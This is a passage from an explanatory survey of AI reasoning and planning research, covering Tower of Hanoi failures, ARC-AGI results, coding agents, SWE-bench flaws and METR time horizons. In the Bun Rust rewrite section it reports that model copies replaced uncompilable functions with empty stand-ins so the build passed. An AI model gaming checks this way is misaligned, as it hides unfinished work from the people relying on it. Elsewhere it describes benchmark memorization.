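Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often got stuck moving disks back and forth, though the moves were legal.

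The same model did much better on River Crossing, solving puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are long but easy, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor is ever without their own agent. Repeating this takes all 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which makes this pattern impossible. The study covers only one model, with ten attempts per puzzle, but it confirms the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and shows that the failure on River Crossing was not general.

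Lawsen's last objection was to the form of the answer. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right nearly every time, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. So the models knew the method. However, this well-known program is probably in their training data, as Shojaee and colleagues reply. A computer would also carry out the 32,767 moves, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the models could not reliably carry out the moves themselves.

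### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, so a collapse is not proof of a limit on what the model understands. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ.

For p = 0.99 and 100 steps, this is about 37%. For p = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, it is also about 37%. Cutting the error rate to a hundredth of its value allows the model to work for a hundred times as long. In the Tower of Hanoi, every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99% of moves right soon stops solving the puzzle at all:

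| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

These figures are similar to what the reasoning models achieved, so the collapse at eight or nine disks is weak evidence of a barrier in reasoning. The same explanation doesn't work for River Crossing. A model that rarely completes 11 moves must be getting many of them wrong, so the difficulty there is finding the right moves.

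Yann LeCun used the formula in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed to fail on long tasks. But a step is not the same as a token, and the formula doesn't account for a model's ability to correct mistakes it notices.

Errors can also cluster, so average accuracy per step is not enough to predict success on a long task. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right because it gets every step wrong in one run out of a hundred and every step right in the others. It then completes 99% of its runs, however long they are. But a model that always fails on one particular step never completes a run that includes that step, even if it gets the other 9,999 steps right.

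The puzzle results show signs of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before the 50th move with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token instead of sampling from the probabilities.

### Following a plan without having to make one

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named words one at a time, and the model had to keep a running total of their numbers. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −40, the total after both is −28. The task requires no planning or knowledge beyond the list.

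When models had to answer without writing any reasoning, almost all of them got the first total right. But after 15 words, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having got every total right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% on each total would not have fallen below 50% until the 69th word.

The models became less accurate at individual steps as the task went on. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so wrong totals carried forward don't explain the decline. The more mistakes the researchers inserted into the record of earlier answers, the more new mistakes the models made at the hundredth step. Very large models coped well with a long record of correct answers, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate, possibly because models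 learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each step without referring back to their earlier answers. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, let them write out their reasoning, and looked for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

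| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. DeepSeek-V3, which is larger than many reasoning models, could not complete more than six steps when it had to answer immediately. This fits the proofs about chain of thought, though addition is an easy case because the numbers can be added in any order, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the moves before it.

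### A million moves without an error

If mistakes in a model's earlier output cause new ones, one remedy is to hide that output from the model. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method called atomic decomposition, in which the model receives only the current state of a puzzle and returns one move and the next state. A wrong state still carries over to the following step, so the method also needs a way to catch errors.

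Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting for this. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't a reasoning model. For each move, the system did the following:

1. It gave the model a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.
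2. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and asked again.
3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then went on to the next move with that answer.

If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote with a margin of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. With a margin of two votes, the chance of completing the puzzle is about 35%, and with a margin of three it is 99.9%.

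Voting works so well only because the task is split into single moves. Two copies of a model that makes occasional mistakes will often agree on one move, but rarely on a thousand in a row. When Sinha and colleagues took votes on complete answers, voting helped only a little.

The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. If a model gets a step wrong more often than right, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, usually because the model's reasoning had become muddled.

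This success doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that supplying an algorithm doesn't help, because recursive pseudocode requires the model to remember which parts of the recursion it has yet to finish, while other strategies don't. For an even number of disks, one can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The position and the previous move then determine the next move.

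The system resembles the agent by Qiao and colleagues, in which a transformer applied the rules while other software provided the memory and the loop. People had chosen the strategy and decided how to split the task, so the model didn't have to plan. An ordinary program could print the same million moves in about a second. The result is evidence that unreliable steps can produce a reliable computation, at least for tasks that somebody knows how to divide into small steps with clear answers. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether there are important problems for which such a division is impossible or impractical to find.

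### Newer models on their own

Corrêa and colleagues tested planning without such help. They wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Sokoban, scheduling an elevator and delivering packages. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and required plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. A separate program checked the plans but did not give the models the feedback that Kambhampati had proposed. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

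| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes when the names changed, much like the early models on PlanBench. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models, lost about 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026 and the newest model in the comparison, lost only 6%, so it relied very little on familiar words.

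Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have relied on recalling familiar problems, but recall is unlikely to explain most of its success. In its chain of thought, the model often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, identifying Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the pushing. It never recognized the other four kinds, yet it solved only seven fewer of those problems with random names than with normal ones.

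GPT-5 produced one correct plan with 1,729 steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step would have about a one in 35 million chance of doing that without an error. However, the plan was for an elevator, which can take one passenger after another, so a long plan doesn't necessarily require looking far ahead. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This takes more moves than necessary but avoids most of the search.

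The classical planners remained ahead where such methods are less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, and 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 34 for LAMA. Any valid plan counted as a solution in this comparison. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

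Even so, these results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, and they are hard to reconcile with Chollet's prediction that long-term planning would stay out of reach. The results come from models that write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, on problems with complete and exact rules. The table may understate what the best models can now do, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than all the models in it.

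The language models also need far more hardware than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips.

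## The ARC-AGI tests of inferring an unfamiliar rule

In those planning tests, the models received complete rules. In 2019 Chollet published a test in which the whole task is to work out the rules.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how skilled it already is, because skill can come from an enormous amount of practice. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human player and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar board game from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same terms, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which now runs the tests.

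Each task in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid and gets two attempts. One typical rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. A small made-up task with this rule could look like this, with numbers for colours and 0 for empty cells:

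```
First pair                 Second pair
3 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       2 2 2 0      2 2 2 0
0 0 5 5  ->  0 0 5 5       0 0 0 0  ->  0 0 0 0
0 0 5 5      0 0 5 5       5 0 0 4      0 0 0 0
7 7 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 4      0 0 0 0
```

Judging by the first pair, the rule could be to keep the 5s, the square or the largest shape. In the second pair, the 5 disappears and a line remains, so of these three rules, only keeping the largest shape fits both pairs.

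Every task has a different rule, so memorizing the solution to one doesn't solve another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks assume only knowledge that children typically have by age four, such as what counts as an object. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

### Predicting the grid or finding a program

A network can read the examples and output the new grid directly. Or a computer can search for a program that produces the right output for every example and then run it on the new grid. A program for the task above would find the connected shapes, count the cells in each, and erase all but the largest.

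Unlike a directly predicted grid, a program can be tested on the examples. A program that keeps the 5s works for the first pair but not for the second, so the search rejects it. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 10 billion of five. Chollet therefore favoured what he calls deep learning-guided program search, which uses a network to choose which programs to try.

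At first, search did better than neural networks. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 solved none that year, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder tasks. People take about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program search on ARC-AGI-2 without using a neural network. The search solved 13.33% of the public tasks, with 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC, the network that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The 24% and 31.53% scores are only roughly comparable, because they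 probably come from different sets of tasks. Still, the search seems to solve some tasks that the network misses.

Researchers at Cognizant built a small transformer to supply candidate grids to an evolutionary search for the right one. The search worked less well than they had hoped, but the transformer predicted grids well by itself. It has 75 million weights, and after about four hours of training on ARC data on one graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

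Others have language models write the programs. Chollet and colleagues describe one system by Jeremy Berman that writes rules in English and another by Eric Pang that writes them in Python and builds up a library of useful functions. Both systems generate many candidate rules, check them against the example pairs, and use the results to improve the next round.

### Training on the task itself

The best competition entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, in which the network adjusts its weights for each task by training a little further on that task's example pairs before predicting the answer. Rotating the grids or swapping colours provides extra examples. In the made-up task, the largest shape remains the largest after either change.

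Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, and NVARC used it in 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat it as a form of program search in which gradient descent adjusts the weights until they encode a program for a single task. Chollet had earlier described deep learning as training a network first and then applying what it had learned.

Very small networks can also do surprisingly well. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. It holds a draft answer and a list of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working numbers several times, using the question and the draft, and then revises the draft.

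CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has just 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The loss measures how many bits it takes to describe the puzzle using the network, so training favours short descriptions, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. This is far below human performance, but it is hard to explain as interpolation between stored examples, because the network had never seen another puzzle.

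### o3 and how Chollet explained it

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, and nobody had yet tested a version without that training.

| Test | System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 6 samples per task | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 1,024 samples per task | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
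| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |

ARC Prize later recalculated the costs for o3 from the price of a related model. It had paid people about $5 per task.

Chollet had not expected this. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. If none fits, the model fails, however large it is. In his view, o3 can combine stored pieces into a new program, which it writes as a chain of thought. For example, it might already have programs for finding shapes, comparing sizes and erasing cells, and would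 only have to combine them in the order this task requires.

He concluded that o3 was a form of the program search he had proposed, though he admitted that he was speculating about how it worked. He also saw two differences. The programs o3 searches are in English, so another model has to judge them, whereas a computer can run Python code and compare the result with the examples. And o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written or labelled, so it could not learn to search by itself, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play board games.

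The second difference has become smaller. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents tasks and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the model trains on its successful reasoning, so people don't have to write any of the examples.

### Whether the puzzles had become familiar

ARC-AGI-2 was difficult even for o3, as Chollet expected. But the best score that ARC Prize published for a language model on this test rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

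ARC Prize doubts that this is all due to better reasoning. If a company uses the loop described above to train on millions of similar puzzles, few of the hidden tasks will be unfamiliar. Chollet's 2017 argument about dense training examples applies here too, except that the examples are now chains of reasoning rather than answers.

The main evidence comes from the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. That doesn't show how much the puzzles helped, since the public tasks have been online since 2019 and are probably in the training data of most large models. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect or tell whether it was intentional.

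### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has up to seven actions, but no instructions or stated goal. In one game, LS20, the player has to discover that touching a marker rotates the symbol they carry, and that they must make the symbol match a target and reach that target before running out of energy.

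The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. With 100 actions, it gets 1%. This makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more than early ones.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two of about ten people completed each one on their first try. An average person would score much lower. OpenAI estimated 48% for the public games.

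When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common mistakes. The models noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook the game for a different one they knew, or completed a level without learning anything useful for the next. These mistakes closely resemble the local generalization that Chollet described in 2017.

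### How much the model may remember

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers found this odd for a model that had finished a Pokémon game, so they examined the harness, the software that ARC Prize used to run the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems they found.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so that limit left room for at most about 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

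Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that software built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every API user were fair. ARC Prize had a good reason to exclude benchmark-specific software. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specially built harness and 97.1% with one, but the same harness left it at 0% in another game.

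ARC Prize now reports two scores. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models:

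| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. People received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

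TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

It is also misleading to credit the harness with the other 37 points. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization, but ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter only affects what the model remembers. It doesn't explain the games or search for moves. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. Still, the gap shows how much a score can depend on the software around a network.

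With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level, so it excludes those who got stuck. ARC Prize had predicted that models would still need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games, and now says this is true only of brute-force methods.

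### Notes in prose or in code

The games also allow a direct test of Chollet's preference for executable programs. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a language model writes its theory of the game as code. Other software runs this code on every recorded move and reports each wrong prediction. Once the code predicts all the recorded moves correctly, the software can use it to search for a series of moves that should win. It then plays them one at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the code's prediction.

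The researchers also removed or replaced one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 played ten difficult public games with each version.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for moves | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In one level, the player has to fit pieces together without overlaps. The model with prose notes kept going back over the rules and took 1,219 actions, while the model with code tried out arrangements on the computer and took 279. Stopping after a wrong prediction helped even more than using code. Without this check, the model once assumed it could reuse a refuelling station and carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy.

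The complete system reached 99.2% on all 25 public games with Claude Fable 5, but ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of progress. Its staff released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Comparing the system's versions is more informative because they all used the same model and games.

In the Standard harness, Astra could not run code, but it invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games.

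### What Chollet kept, and the case against him

In 2017 Chollet considered reasoning out of reach for deep learning. By 2026 his foundation was writing that current models excel at it. The press still repeats his older podcast remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted it in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but the remark isn't a response to Astra.

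He still gives the same explanation for his original claim, and his 2025 textbook repeats it almost word for word. He also maintains that machine reasoning depends on knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training data cover the subject and there is a way to check the answers. They thought going further would require new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

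Chollet sees the success of reasoning models as support for program search. Some evidence supports this view. Language models that answer without a long chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. For its best score, o3 produced 1,024 samples per task but could submit only two answers, which required some way of choosing among the samples.

The opposing view is that deep learning did what he had ruled out. GPT-3 already wrote text by feeding each token back into the network. As far as outsiders know, o3 and Astra are the same kind of network, trained differently and allowed to write much more. If any string of useful thoughts counts as a program, and producing it counts as a search, almost any success would confirm his theory.

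This objection is stronger for Astra than for o3. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it had only its own text and no code interpreter or planning software. Chollet had expected reasoning to come from combining networks with search, memory and other ordinary software, and much less of this was necessary than he thought. The result doesn't refute what he wrote about networks that turn an input straight into an output. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the games were to Astra, because the public ones had been available for more than five months and outsiders cannot see what OpenAI trained on.

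ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. For its next tests, ARC Prize is looking at open-ended innovation and at AI systems that improve themselves, although at least the second is not easy for ordinary people.

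## Programming and long tasks in practice

Chollet's most concrete prediction in 2017 was that nobody could train a model to turn product descriptions into codebases. Language models now write whole programs, but rarely in one go from a description. Programmers mostly use them as coding agents, where a harness lets the model read and change files and run programs.

### How a coding agent works

Suppose a program crashes when it computes the average of an empty list. An agent might fix it like this:

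1. The model writes a command that searches the code for "average". The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's text.
2. The model opens the file it has found. The function divides by the length of the list, which is 0 for an empty list.
3. The model changes the function to return 0 for empty lists.
4. The model runs the project's tests. One fails with the message "expected None, got 0", because another part of the program uses None to mean "no data".
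5. The model replaces the 0 with None and runs the tests again. They all pass, so it stops.

The network chose every step and wrote all the code, but it learned about None from the test. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, helps in a similar way: it rejects code that breaks the language's rules and reports the line at fault. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, one wrong move ruined the whole answer. An agent, by contrast, can repair a mistake if a compiler or test reveals it, but otherwise the mistake stays in the program.

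### SWE-bench, from 2% to retirement

In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that the project's developers had already resolved. The model receives the report and the old code, and has to write the change without seeing the tests used to check it. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a change counts as correct only if it passes tests that the old code failed and breaks nothing that worked before.

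In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. A search program chose which files the model saw, and the model had to write the change without running any code. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but this was for agents, which can search files and run code themselves. The problems were also different. They came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI selected to try to exclude unfair ones. Better networks therefore account for only part of the increase.

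That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't ask for, as when a problem described one bug but its tests covered three.

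59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. A perfect programmer who failed all of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit. Models could also pass unfair tests by remembering the answers, since the projects and their bug fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its solution from only the problem's identification number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

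OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, although it found signs that models had memorized some of those problems too. These signs were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

### Programming contests

Contest problems are new, so models cannot have memorized the answers. At the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each problem has an exact statement, and a program counts only if it gives the right output on hidden tests within a time limit.

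An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems under the same time limit, the best student team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Both AI systems solved one problem that no student team did, which was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible.

OpenAI's system used GPT-5 and an experimental model that also chose which answers to submit. It solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest problem on the ninth, so the judges' tests helped it with only one problem. Google's system used several agents that ran and tested their own code before submitting it. These results are more direct evidence than SWE-bench against the claim that programming is out of reach, because the models had to devise algorithms themselves. However, the programs are short and the problems are fully specified.

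### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig code had crashed and leaked memory because programmers forgot to release it or released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with up to about 64 copies running at once:

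1. He spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Other copies worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, the model translated all the rest. One copy wrote each piece, and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. This took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and nothing worked yet.
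3. Once the model had sorted out parts of the code that depended on each other in circles, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, or one for every 33 lines of the original. The copies divided these up and fixed them.
4. The copies then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The new version passed every test on all six platforms 11 days after the work began. Sumner puts the computing cost at about $165,000, and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

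The work still needed supervision, even with the compiler and tests. At one point, when some functions would not compile, copies of the model replaced them with empty stand-ins, which did compile. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. Early on, some copies had also undone each other's work.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check in Zig always runs, while the Rust version is left out of the released program, along with any code inside it. One such check also added a file to a list, so the released program no longer added the file.

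Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the result. But the port is in real use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, searched the installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files whose paths match Bun's.

The port is impressive as programming, but it is almost the opposite of Chollet's example, because it required no decisions about how the product should behave. The Zig code already defined what every function should do, and Bun's tests make about a million separate checks.

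### Building from a description

Sometimes there is a clear target but no code to translate. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. The result had about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel. But C has a detailed written standard and large collections of tests, and Carlini used an existing compiler to locate the files the new one compiled incorrectly.

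Anthropic also said in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build an app like the office chat program Slack (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). This is closer to what Chollet described, though it is the company's own claim. "Like Slack" is also a more precise description than it seems, because the model's training data contain a lot about Slack.

Vibe Code Bench (2026), a benchmark from the company Vals AI, tests this more systematically. Models build web applications from scratch based on written descriptions. Another program then clicks through the finished applications to check whether tasks such as signing up work. The best model in the original comparison scored about 60%. Models that tested their own applications while building them tended to score higher.

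Models can turn many product descriptions into working code, which Chollet thought training could not achieve. They do it mostly by running their drafts and correcting them. The network writes and repairs the code, but it still depends on ordinary software, such as compilers and tests, to find the errors.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can do. It introduced the measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

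METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success based on how long the task takes people. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the agent's chance of success is 50% and 80%.

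For Claude Opus 4.6, these figures are about 12 hours and about 70 minutes. A curve of METR's type that passes through both is roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/12)^0.6)

where t is the human time in hours. A 100-hour task would have a 22% chance of success. To reach 99%, the task would have to be one that takes a person about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so this last figure only shows how gradually the curve falls.

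The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the series in round numbers:

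| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months. METR's first paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

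### How far to trust the horizon

METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The newest models solve most of the tasks METR had, leaving too few failures to set a firm upper limit on the estimate. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 is already 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

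The scale is also uneven at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The tenfold increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly within this range, so it was probably a smaller improvement than the roughly fourfold increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, if the fourfold figure is right.

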